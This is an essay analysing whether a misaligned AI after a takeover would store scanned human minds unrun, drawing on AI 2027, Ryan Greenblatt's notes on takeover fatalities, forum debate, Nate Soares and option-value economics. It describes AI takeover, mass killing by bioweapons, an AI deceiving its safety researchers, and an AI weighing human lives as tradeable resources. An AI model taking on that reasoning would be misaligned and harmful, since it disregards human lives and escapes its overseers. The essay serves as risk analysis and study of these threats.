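# Why an AI might store human minds and never run them

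## Stored minds, running minds and the choice an AI would face

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about a takeover, in which misaligned AIs (those whose goals differ from what their makers intended) gain effectively all power over the world. People might die in a takeover, or live on under the AIs' control. The AIs might also do something in between and keep a copy of each person's mind as data.

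*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes that possibility near its end. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds ever more capable AIs, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI, Agent-4, that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. Agent-4 designs its successor, which strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. The result is a joint AI, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted goals of both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people stand in the way of its expanding factories and releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival".

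The copies appear once more, in the closing paragraph, where they "sit in a memory bank somewhere" beside the genomes of the Earth's animals and plants, never run, while robots spread through the solar system. A footnote reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

The scene is weak evidence. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it notes that its authors hope none of it happens. It also warns that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and it compares guessing the strategy of an AI far above human ability to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The sentence about brain scans comes at the end of that chain of guesses, and no calculation supports it.

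Two details of the story bear on motive. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 almost no concern for what humans want, about as much as most humans have for what insects want, so kindness is a poor explanation of the scans. And when Agent-4 has to decide which of its many drives are its real goals, it postpones most of the decision and builds its successor to gather power and resources. The story does not connect this with the brain scans, but an AI that does not yet know what it will want has a clear reason to keep something it could never make again. Most of the argument for storing minds depends on that reason.

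### Scans, records and emulations

A scan is a measurement of a brain detailed enough, in principle, to reproduce how that brain works. Hospital scans are far less detailed than this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest procedure neuroscientists have. Researchers first record the activity of the living brain. After death they fix the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. They image the sections, typically with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each nerve cell from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The procedure destroys the brain and produces data about its activity and structure.

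A record is the stored data from one person's scan, and an AI's archive is all the records it keeps. An emulation is a program, made from a record, that reproduces the person's thinking when run. Forum writers often call an emulation an "upload".

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it also produces those outputs through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory in the copied brain or report that it was missing. So an AI that destroyed a person and kept their letters, photographs and recordings could later produce something that talked like them but lacked most of what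 the brain had contained.

The web summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists minimum conditions for an emulation: the model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the connections between them, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron as at least a single point, and operate on the timescale at which neurons fire. The report treats faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so a model could meet all these conditions and still be a poor likeness of the person.

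### A file and a running program

Someone who stops halfway through a video game can save it to a file that records the position of every character and how far the story has gone. While the file is on the disk, nothing happens in the game, whether it stays there overnight or for ten years. When the player loads it, the machine works out each moment from the one before, and the game continues from where it stopped. Keeping the file takes some disk space, while playing takes a working machine and power for as long as the game goes on. The player can also copy the file and play from the copy, leaving the original as it was.

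A record is to an emulation what a saved game is to a game being played. Today's AI models have the same two forms, and the plot of *AI 2027* depends on this more than once. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models as a file of several terabytes, which is useless to them until they run it. In the ending where the company slows down, researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, run each one in isolation and ask them all the same questions. Because the versions can't agree on a story, their lies contradict one another.

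To pause an emulation is to stop computing its next moment and keep its present state in storage. A paused emulation is therefore, computationally, the same thing as a record: data from which a computer could start, with no computing under way. Their contents may differ. A record straight from the scanner holds the person as they were when the robots reached them, whereas an emulation that someone paused after a year of running also holds a year of new memories. Raw images from a scan may also need a great deal of processing before any program can start from them. But in both cases nothing goes on in the meantime. (Whether a person in that state is dead is a question on which the writers in this debate disagree.)

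### What the argument takes for granted

No one has scanned a human brain in the sense above or emulated one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have complete wiring maps for the roundworm *C. elegans* and for adult fruit flies, and have imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish. No method has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron and spike by spike, in any organism. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain have run on large computer clusters, but these were feasibility studies with simplified biology. No one knows which details a faithful emulation would need. Candidates include hormones, the supporting cells around the neurons and even single molecules. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expresses fair confidence that human brain emulation will come, and puts it "likely a few decades away".

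The robots in *AI 2027* have a harder job than today's neuroscientists because their subjects are already dead. Unless the AI had recorded those people's brains while they were alive, it would have only the brains' structure to work from, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring a brain's function directly from its structure an unsolved problem. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which announces a review led by Ruohan Zhang, also says that the accuracy of a copy of one person's brain depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure.

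The debate therefore assumes that a future AI, far more capable at neuroscience than people are now, could make adequate brain scans and build emulations from them. It would have to make the scans while there were still brains to scan, but it could store them until it learned how to turn them into working programs. If emulation proved impossible, the scans would only be records of anatomy, and the AI would have no choice to make about running anyone.

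### Four policies

An AI that had taken power, and that could both scan and emulate, would have four broad policies open to it.

1. Destroy the minds. People die and the AI keeps no scan of them. This is an irreversible choice in the strict sense, one that cannot be undone at any price. No later wealth or skill would recover a person of whom no record exists.

2. Store the minds and run none. The AI scans everyone and computes nothing. It can start an emulation later, or delete the record later, so the main decision stays open. It cannot give back the original brain, which scanning of the known kind destroys.

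3. Store the minds and run some. The AI also runs emulations of certain people, for a time or indefinitely. It can pause any of them, and if it works from copies the original records stay as they were. It cannot take back what the running emulations have lived through, or recover the computing power they used.

4. Keep people physically alive, in shelters or on an Earth that the AI leaves more or less intact. The AI can still scan them afterwards and move to any of the other policies. The irreversible part here is time, because an AI that holds back its expansion for the sake of living people loses resources that it will never reach. Anyone who dies before a scan is lost as well.

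An AI could combine these options, for example by keeping a few thousand people alive in a shelter and everyone else in storage. The order in which it can move between them matters more. It can go from living people to records and from records to nothing, but it cannot go back from nothing. Whether it can go from records back to living people is less clear. *AI 2027* does not specify whether "revival" means a new body or only a running program.

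Keeping people alive, then, seems to have more option value than storing them, because living people leave every other policy available. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The case for storage has to be that records keep nearly all of those choices open with less effort. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post on how many people misaligned AIs would kill, argues that "The upload version gives you a lot more option value". The AI could offer uploads to the widest range of buyers, meaning other agents, such as alien civilisations, that might reward it for having kept humans. It could also rebuild the solar system for any buyer who wanted one, and would lose only those who insisted on the original, undisturbed. Greenblatt thinks storage would save little effort, since rounding people up takes time whether the AI means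 to scan them or to shelter them.

The same commenter adds that the AI would have to choose early, before it had built its largest computers and before it knew whether aliens exist or what they might pay for. It would know the least at that point, and the destructive policy would rule out the most options.

### Where the views divide

Storing a record of a mind takes few resources. Running an emulation takes more, and it keeps using them for as long as it runs. A misaligned AI does not know what uses, if any, it may later find for human minds, and destroying the only record of a person cannot be undone. The question is whether a wish to keep its options open would lead the AI to store every mind and run none of them.

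There are three views on what the AI would do. The first is that it would store everyone and run nobody, because a record keeps future uses available and running it only uses more resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines uploads that stay paused until there is a reason to start them, such as a meeting with an alien AI that values biological minds, but thinks such a meeting very improbable. The second view, which Greenblatt holds, is that an AI that made uploads would probably run some of them. He argues in his reply that this would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that he expects the AI to do it if it has "literally any motive to run them". The third view is that the AI would keep nothing. Several commenters doubt that a faint interest in humans would lead it to use any resources on them, since an AI that asked what best to do with each block of resources might find a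 better use every time. These are opinions, and Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

The disagreement is about four questions. The first is how many resources it would take to make, keep and run the records. The second is what the records could be used for, because some uses would require a running mind and others might require only the data, and a few thousand records might serve as well as eight billion. The third is whether a record loses anything by lying unrun for a very long time. If it does, storage is not a neutral way to put off the decision. The fourth is whether a powerful AI would bother. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have little to do with their other work, even when doing so would take very few resources. He thinks AIs in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might do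 better, though he does not rule out that they would never get round to it.

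## The case for storing every mind and running none

People who think an AI would keep human minds as data have mostly said so in forum comments and in asides in essays on other subjects. They roughly agree on what the AI would do but suggest quite different motives.

One such comment replies to Alexey Turchin, who argues that a misaligned AI would have selfish reasons to keep people alive. The AI might meet aliens who care what happened to humans, or it might be in a simulation whose owners are watching how it treats them. The commenter replied that an AI with the computing power of a whole star would take on little risk and give up little benefit by wiping out the people alive today and keeping "a few yotta bytes of data in cold storage". The data would hold human genomes and connectomes (maps of the connections between neurons), from which the AI could recreate humans if it ever needed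 them. A yottabyte is 10^24 bytes, or about 125 terabytes for each of eight billion people. An AI could keep this data for possible later use without caring about humans at all.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, instead assumes that AIs care about people very slightly. It argues that they would take nearly everything in the reachable universe but leave humanity a small share, because sparing humanity would require so little. A reader objected that the AIs' construction work would sooner or later get in people's way. The reply was that "the cheapest option might be to digitize everyone", and to run them as emulations or rebuild their bodies at a more convenient time. The AIs would want to build quickly because, by the reply's estimate, the expansion of the universe carries about one galaxy out of reach every few years.

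The third statement comes from Max Harms, who researches AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Nectome*, he reported on a visit to the company of that name, which aims to preserve the brains of dying people so that later technology might revive them. He bought two of its preservations, and admits that a lifelong enthusiasm for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) probably biases his views. Nectome then hired him to write more. In the first of the paid essays, from 2026, he asks whether a very rich person would "burn your great-grandmother's notes for fuel" or keep them "safely tucked away, just in case". He suggests that an AI civilisation might likewise keep preserved people, because no other star will have produced them and they might interest an AI curious about its own history. He adds that even an AI that wanted only to pile up bitcoin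 could sell them to aliens. But he says he doesn't put much hope in such stories.

Nate Soares, of the same institute, has also acknowledged that an AI that killed everyone might save scans of their brains in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans.

These writers describe an AI that runs none of the records until it has a reason to, so the records would stay unrun forever only if no reason turned up. None of the writers claims that the AI would leave them unrun whatever happened, and the comment about digitising everyone clearly implies that a reason will turn up.

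Turchin answered that scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a very young AI, so it might have to keep people alive until it had more, and by then it would have less use for their atoms. The commenter agreed about scanning but thought the AI would need very few resources to freeze brains, or to fix them chemically and set them in plastic, and could scan them at any later time.

Nectome's work gives some idea of what that would take. According to Harms, Aurelia Song, who later co-founded the company, and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy combined extreme cold with glutaraldehyde, a chemical that glues proteins in place. They won prizes for preserving the fine structure of a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. The fluid has to go in fast, because without oxygen the brain's small blood vessels begin to swell shut after a few minutes. Within about fifteen minutes the fluid can no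 longer reach most of the brain, although some of the structure lasts longer. Song's team needed twenty-two minutes to preserve a pig in 2021 and now needs about five. If this is a guide, an AI could put off scanning for as long as it liked, but it would have to preserve people when it killed them or soon after.

### Where the idea of option value comes from

The economic argument for keeping something "just in case" dates from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and the planner will later know more about how much the wilderness and the development are worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that if she develops whenever the expected benefits of development exceed those of preservation, she will tend to develop too much. Her comparison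 leaves out an extra benefit of keeping the land wild, which is that she can still act on what she learns later. This holds even if she is indifferent to risk.

Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He called a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces the variety of later choices for a long time. He showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, and he named this the "irreversibility effect".

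Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned the idea into a general account of business decisions in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An early example in the book goes roughly like this. A firm can build a factory for $1,600, which it can never get back. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. If interest is 10% a year, building today brings an expected profit of $600, so the usual advice would be to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit, in today's money, is $773. Waiting means giving up a year's sales, but the firm avoids owning a factory if the price falls.

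Deleting an archive of human minds would permanently remove the AI's choice to run them, while running them would use computing power it could not recover. Storing the minds without running them avoids both losses, so someone who thinks in terms of option value will find storage attractive even for an AI that is indifferent to people.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are inventions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They stand for amounts of whatever the AI values.

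Suppose that making and keeping an archive of every human mind takes 1 unit of resources, and running them all takes 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that some use for running human minds will appear, and that this use would be worth 5,000 units. If the AI destroys the minds, it uses nothing and gains nothing. If it stores them, it uses 1 unit to keep a chance worth 50 units on average. That is too little to justify running everyone now.

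| Policy | If no use appears (99%) | If a use appears (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Store, and run from the start | −1,001 | 3,999 | −951 |
| Store, and run only if the use appears | −1 | 3,999 | 39 |

The last column is an average weighted by the chances. For running from the start it is 0.01 × 5,000 − 1,000 − 1 = −951. For storing and waiting it is 0.01 × (5,000 − 1,000) − 1 = 39. The AI that waits averages 990 more than the AI that runs everyone at once. The entire difference is the running cost it avoids in the 99% of cases where nobody ever wants the minds, so it never runs them.

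Storing the minds breaks even with destroying them when the chance of a use is one in 4,000, or 0.025%. The AI should store them if it thinks a use is likelier than that, and destroy them if it thinks a use is less likely.

No one knows whether the real chances are above or below break-even. Turchin, making his own case, thought that a young AI should give at least a 10% chance to being in a simulation and about 10% to meeting aliens, with a 10% chance in each case that having preserved humans would matter. Together that comes to about 2%, eighty times the break-even chance in the example.

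But Turchin was estimating what the AI would gain by preserving humans, and he doesn't think freezing them should count. He proposes that people commit in advance to simulating unfriendly AIs, and state that an AI that merely freezes everyone is not friendly. If the owners of a simulation applied the same standard, the AI would gain nothing from them by storing minds, and only the 1% from aliens would be left.

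The commenter who wrote about cold storage had a different doubt. They said that the argument depends sensitively on how small the chance is, and that an AI might not know or believe the chance was large enough when it had to choose.

### Three conditions

Waiting has option value only if there is uncertainty, the alternative cannot be undone, and there is a chance to learn something before the choice has to be made. Changing the example to remove any one of these conditions removes the advantage of waiting.

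The AI has a reason to store minds without running them only if it is unsure whether a use for them will appear. If it knew that no use would ever appear, it should destroy the records, because storing them would lose 1 and destroying them would lose nothing. If it knew that the use would come, it would have no reason to hold off on running them, because storing first and running from the start both yield 3,999.

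Irreversibility matters because an AI that could get people back some other way wouldn't need to store them. Suppose it could destroy everyone now and rebuild them later from nothing, using 100 units of resources. It would need to rebuild them in only 1% of cases, so rebuilding would use 1 unit on average, the same as the archive. If rebuilding took fewer than 100 units, destroying everyone would be the better policy for the AI.

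A comment on Turchin's argument compares killing people and keeping their data to wiping out bacteria, which is no loss to a person as long as people can rediscover anything the bacteria might have provided. But if that were true of humans, the AI wouldn't need to store yottabytes of their data. The case for storing it is that nobody can rediscover a particular person.

How much the AI loses by destroying scans therefore depends on what it might later want. Another comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence could skip uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data, with AIs that pretend to be humans as the first society and internet archives to restore the culture. Under this plan, everyone now living would die, but humanity would still have a future. If the AI only ever needed humans in general, genomes would be enough and a full archive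 of brains would have little option value. Destroying the scans would be an important permanent loss only if the AI later had a use for the actual people of the 2020s or 2030s.

The chance to learn is easier to overlook. Suppose the AI must make a final decision now, before any news about possible uses arrives, on whether its records will ever run. Running everyone yields −951, keeping records that will never run yields −1, and destroying them yields 0, the best of the three. The 1% chance and the 5,000 are unchanged, but the AI can no longer wait to learn whether there is a use for the minds and run them only if there is.

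So option value can be zero even when the future is very uncertain, if the AI will learn nothing new, will learn it too late to act on, or will learn something that wouldn't change its decision. If the use in the example were worth 900 instead of 5,000, the AI wouldn't spend 1,000 to run the minds even when the use appeared, and the 1 it spent on the archive would be wasted. An AI that had already explored everything it could reach and settled what it wanted would gain no option value from keeping anything.

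The news could be about the AI's own goals rather than the outside world. Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, for instance, has not yet settled its goals. Economic theory allows for this case too. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps showed, under fairly mild conditions, that a person who always likes to have more choices behaves as if unsure of their own future tastes.

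People store things for uses they can't yet name, and *those who make history*, an essay promoting Nectome, gives examples. NASA kept some containers from the 1972 Apollo 17 mission sealed because its scientists expected later generations to have better instruments. Curators opened one of the last in 2022 and extracted its trapped gases with technology that had not existed in 1972. In 1975 Kurt Benirschke began freezing animal DNA at what became San Diego's Frozen Zoo, without knowing that cloning was coming. The essay contrasts these cases with the Egyptian mummies that merchants ground up for medicine and pigment.

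An advocate chose these successes, and the essay leaves out the things that people stored and never used. The moon samples also differ from a stored mind because opening a container may spoil the sample for later tests, so the scientists had to choose between using a sample early and using it well. Running a copy of a record doesn't damage the record, so the AI's only reason in the example for not running people is the resources it would take. If running them took almost no resources, the case for leaving them all unrun would be much weaker.

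### What the example takes for granted

The table favours storage so clearly because it leaves several things out.

The argument assumes that running minds early adds nothing to their later value. But a buyer might pay more for people who had been living all along than for people the AI had stored. In the example, with a 1% chance of a use, running from the start matches waiting only if it raises the value of the use by 99,000, about twenty times the original figure. If the benefit were instead certain and immediate, for instance because the AI wanted to study how people behave, it would need to exceed only 990. Running a few people would cost far less than 1,000, so a much smaller benefit would justify it.

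The example also assumes that the AI will recognise the use when it comes. Even if it noticed the use only one time in forty, it would still break even, because the value of the choice would fall from 40 to 1, which is as much as is lost by keeping the archive. False alarms are much more dangerous. Each one loses 1,000, so wrongly running everyone in just 4% of the futures with no use would wipe out the whole gain of 39. An AI that doubted its own judgement about when to run minds would have some reason to require very strong evidence before running them, or to delete the archive.

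The case also assumes that the record still works. An archive with a one in forty chance of being usable breaks even as well, but these chances multiply. If the AI has a 10% chance of noticing the use and the record has a 10% chance of working by then, the combined chance is 1%, and storing loses.

The table ignores time, so a gain of 40 counts the same whether it arrives next year or in a million years. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objects that a superintelligence that discounts the future at all might care more about finishing its immediate goals than about the long-term survival of humans. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a gain of 40 shrinks to 1 in about 370 years, and any later use wouldn't justify the archive. A meeting with aliens could easily take longer. The argument therefore suits an AI that values the far future almost as much as the present, and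 has little force for one that mainly wants results soon.

### When the prospect of learning makes an agent less careful

Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that the irreversibility effect is not a general law. People who expect to know more later do not always have reason to do fewer irreversible things now.

In his test, x is the amount of something an agent commits today, π is what the agent will believe after the news arrives, and J(x, π) is the best result the agent can then achieve. The test depends on how much an extra unit of x adds to J, and how that addition varies with π. If the addition is a convex function of π (one that curves upwards), the prospect of better information raises the best x. If it is concave (curving downwards), the prospect of better information lowers the best x. If it is neither, better information can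 move the best x in either direction. Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether the best x rises or falls.

A second invented example shows how the effect can fail. An AI has 20 units of fuel. It can burn fuel today to speed up its expansion, gaining 1 for each unit, or save it, but saved fuel is useful only for dealing with a buyer of human minds. One of two equally likely buyers will come. Preparing for each buyer takes 10 units, and being ready for the one who comes earns 50.

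If the AI won't find out in time which buyer is coming, it should keep all 20 units of fuel and prepare for both, which earns 50. Preparing for only one would earn 25 on average, plus 10 from burning the other 10 units, for a total of 35. If the AI will find out in time, it needs only 10 units in reserve, so it burns the other 10 today and ends up with 60. Burning fuel is irreversible, yet the AI burns more of it because it expects to learn which buyer is coming.

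Better information can only favour storing an archive over destroying it. A destroyed archive is worth 0 whatever the AI finds out, and news can never make a stored archive worth less, since the AI can always ignore the news. Better information may not favour keeping more, though, when the AI chooses how many people to store, in how much detail, and with how much fuel in reserve to run them. An AI that expected to learn which records mattered might reasonably reserve less fuel for running them all.

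Destroying the minds would also leave the AI with something whose worth depends on what it learns later, because the matter and time an archive uses could go into expansion instead. Galaxies that drift out of reach are as unrecoverable as deleted records, and the AI might also learn more about what to do with galaxies. The 1 assigned to the archive in the example has to include those lost options. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the loss at one galaxy every few years out of some four billion within reach, which suggests that a short delay to scan everyone would lose the AI a tiny fraction of what it could own. But a galaxy is a lot to give up for an archive, and the AI would have to give it up before it knew whether anyone would ever want the minds.

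## The case that some stored minds would be run

In the worked example above, the best policy is to leave every record unrun until a use for it appears. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that an AI would leave its whole archive unrun. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he replied to the commenter who imagined an AI leaving its uploads paused because that takes fewer resources than running them. Greenblatt agreed that uploads paused forever count as dead, but said that running some of them is "extremely, extremely relatively cheap on a cosmic scale", so any motive to run them should be enough.

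He guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive. He doesn't count as dead anyone who agrees to become an upload, or who would be fine with it on reflection. Excluding them makes sense only if the AI runs the uploads.

### How small the costs might be

The phrase "on a cosmic scale" is based on estimates in the post. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually have. Sparing the Earth from environmental catastrophe would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less.

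Of the four billion or so galaxies that *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts as within reach, a billionth is four galaxies and a trillionth is 1/250 of one. At a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, the trillionth comes to about 400 million stars. (Some critics think that an AI would care about that absolute amount and ignore the share.)

The shares are guesses, and Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached them. He assumes that the AI's main loss is a short delay at the start of its expansion, that the AI is patient enough for a month's delay to matter very little to it, and that it isn't racing against rival AIs with which it can't coordinate. Each share is a fraction of everything the AI will ever reach, so it would be larger if the AI ended up with only a few galaxies.

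The trillionth looks too low by his own reasoning, since he thinks scanning everyone would delay the AI about as long as sheltering them. If so, making uploads should take nearly as much as keeping people alive, and the thousandfold gap between his two figures mostly disappears.

If that is a mistake, it strengthens Greenblatt's point about running the uploads. Most of the resources would go into getting people into the archive, and running them afterwards would add very little. Greenblatt thinks that once the AI was a few decades into its expansion, giving humans a whole star would use far less than 10^-20 of its resources, which is less than a hundred-millionth of his figure for uploads. In the first few decades the AI would have much less computing power, and running people could take a noticeable part of it.

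### From affordable to done

A simple version of the argument has three steps:

1. An AI that has made an archive gave up resources to make it, so it has some motive for keeping human minds.
2. Running a few of those minds would take very little compared with what the AI has already given up.
3. Therefore the AI will run a few.

The first two steps are plausible, at least after the early decades, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a motive for keeping something may not be a motive for using it. Someone who leaves a spare key with a neighbour doesn't fetch it every evening, even though doing so would be quick and free. They keep it there in case they get locked out, and they gain nothing by using it on any other day.

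In the last section's invented example, storing all eight billion people took one unit and running them took 1,000, so running 1,000 people would take only one 8,000th of a unit. But if the AI's only motive is the 1% chance of finding a use for the minds later, running those people now gains it nothing, so it has no reason to accept even that tiny waste.

Greenblatt's claim is more careful than the three steps because he says the AI would need a motive to run the uploads as well as a motive to make them. With that condition, his claim is close to saying that an AI will do what it wants when doing so takes almost no resources.

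The commenter's argument has a similar gap. If paused uploads use fewer resources than running ones, an AI with no reason to run people will leave them paused. But an AI that gained even one 8,000th of a unit from running 1,000 people would break even. The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI would have any motive to run people before a buyer or some other use appeared. It might care about the people themselves, expect to find buyers who want the people to have gone on living, or need to check that the records work.

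### Care for the people themselves

An AI might care slightly about the people in its archive. In one comment, Greenblatt estimates a roughly 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. In another, he gives a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the way needed. A different commenter, who had thought about the question for some time, put the chance that niceness would save people at no more than about 25%, and their own estimate was much lower. Neither has a way to check these numbers.

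By slight caring, Greenblatt means that the AI would be willing to set aside perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people, and would still be willing after it learned how much it had. If running stored minds took no more than that share, such an AI would run them, because it has in effect already set the resources aside.

But an AI like that would have no reason to run only a few minds. On the figures above, a trillionth of the reachable stars is about one star for every twenty people, which is enough to run everyone who wanted to be run for as long as they liked. This motive is therefore a reason to run nearly the whole archive indefinitely.

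Some people would refuse to be run. One commenter bets that a significant share of people would find uploading more frightening than death, and mentions religious people who would rather die than have an AI trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo. A stored mind can't answer questions unless it is run, so the AI would have to ask people before scanning them, predict their answers, or run each emulation long enough to ask. An AI that had scanned everyone without asking, and cared what they wanted, might therefore run all eight billion for the length of a conversation and then pause the ones who said no.

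An AI that cared about people would also be less likely to have an archive of their minds. Greenblatt expects a slightly kind AI to respect people's wishes, and he thinks keeping them alive in their own bodies would take few extra resources. Any records such an AI did have would mostly be of people whom it, or another AI, had killed during the takeover.

A vaguer fondness for humans might not require running anyone's record. Another commenter suggests that an easily made imitation could satisfy an AI's wish for living humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a child's wish for a pet. A simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, such as a language model trained on people's writing, might be enough. Another reader lists some odd small motives that an AI could pick up in training, including a wish for "lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant". An AI with that wish would need people to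 assist, but they could just as well be invented.

### Buyers who want lives lived

A buyer could give an AI with no feeling for humans a reason to run stored minds. Most of the buyers in this debate are aliens the AI might one day meet. A buyer who pays at the meeting mainly gives the AI a reason to wait, since it can hand over the data or start the emulations then.

Running people before the AI meets a buyer would be worthwhile only if the buyer cared that they had gone on living and would pay for it. One commenter on Greenblatt's post notes that a buyer who would pay extra for people "actually alive instead of on-ice" would probably also want them to have a decent standard of living. To satisfy such a buyer fully, the AI would have to run everyone from the takeover until the meeting, which could be millions of years. It could run fewer people, but if the buyer paid for each life, a town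 of 8,000 would earn only a millionth of the full price.

Other buyers might want the reverse. Someone in the same thread suggests that some aliens who care about humanity would prefer "a pristine stasis copy" to a "stunted" one that had developed by itself for millions of years in poor conditions. Buyers who were only curious about humans might agree. An AI could satisfy both kinds of buyer by running copies and leaving the original records alone, unless those who wanted pristine minds objected to the copies.

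Acausal trade is different because the two sides never meet or communicate, and each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. A distant civilisation might, for example, do something the AI wants because it predicts that the AI will treat its humans well. The AI would have to work out by reasoning alone what such a civilisation would want. If it concluded that the civilisation wanted the stored people to live, it would have to start running them without being asked. It could still delay to think about the problem more, but it would gain nothing by waiting for a visitor.

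Greenblatt thinks it is about 75% likely that trade, acausal or ordinary, would give AIs a reason to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. That estimate assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody is offering more for some other outcome, and both assumptions could easily be false. It also concerns keeping humans alive, so an AI could satisfy many of its trading partners without running any stored minds. The commenter who was sceptical about niceness was even more sceptical about trade. They said they would put the chance of trade saving people from something like death below 1% if they were sure of their own reasoning.

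### Test runs

An AI that didn't care about anyone in its archive, and had no buyer in mind, would still want to know whether the records worked, because it would have made the archive so that it could run the minds later.

People who look after computer systems have the same problem with backups, which may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. They usually find out by restoring some of the backup to a spare machine, and it is much better to do this before the original is lost.

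Brain records need this kind of test more than ordinary files do, because software can confirm that a stored file still matches the one it copied but not that the scan captured what a working emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two ways to test a model of a brain. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings from the real brain that weren't used to fit the model, or connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's. If the two don't match, the scan may have missed some detail of the structure, the recordings may have been too limited or the modelling may be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation "the integrative test of the entire pipeline", because its failures show which measurements to improve next.

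Running a few emulations could reveal faults in an AI's scanning method, but the AI could correct them only while it still had brains to scan. It would therefore do better to scan and run a small number of people, and correct its method before scanning the rest of the eight billion. If the takeover had already killed everyone, the AI would need to have preserved their brains, and it could compare the emulations only with recordings and other people's memories. It could, for example, ask the emulations of two sisters about the same childhood holiday and check whether their answers agreed.

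In the worked example, the chance of a later use was worth 40 units. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scanning method has a fault that would ruin every record, and that running 1,000 people would reveal it in time for the AI to fix it. This test would be worth 4 units, less whatever the repair takes. Running 1,000 people takes one 8,000th of a unit, so before subtracting the repair, the test would be worth 32,000 times what it took. The 10% is also an invented figure, but the test would still be worthwhile if the chance were far smaller.

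The number of test subjects depends on how rare a fault the AI wants to catch. A fault that ruins every record would show up in the first few people. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one record in 1,000, such as damage from one badly adjusted scanner, the AI would need to run about 3,000 people chosen at random. Checking each person's neural firing patterns might take minutes, and checking their memories a few hours of conversation. Zanichelli and colleagues also want an emulation to reproduce how a brain changes over time. To check that people could still learn and didn't slowly go wrong, the AI might have to run them for months or years of their own time.

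The AI might be able to avoid some of these runs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect every kind of data from the same animal and find out which details matter. An AI could do most of its learning that way and then move on to mice. But a mouse can't report that it has lost a memory, so the AI would still learn something new from a few human runs. If it understood brains well enough, it might be able to check a human record by analysing the data, without running anyone, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

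If test runs are possible and necessary, they are the best reason to doubt that an AI would run nobody. The AI would do them for the same reason it stored the minds, to keep its options open, and they don't require kindness or aliens. They would hardly change the number of deaths, though. An AI with only this motive might run 3,000 people for a year and then pause them. On the terms that Greenblatt and the commenter agreed on, if no use for the minds ever appeared, the other eight billion people would count as dead, and so would the 3,000 after their year.

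## The case that nothing would be kept

An AI that saw no use for human minds might never scan anybody. The argument for this begins with Nate Soares, who asks in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) what an AI would do with people if it were truly indifferent to them.

Soares answers that it would kill them, for two reasons. The first is that living things contain energy, which the AI could use to think faster or launch its probes sooner. He recalls, from a calculation he hasn't rechecked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on a square metre. The Sun's far larger supply wouldn't protect anyone, because the AI could take both, and the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. The second reason is safety. People who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could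 build another, and Soares thinks taking those people apart would be easier than guarding against that.

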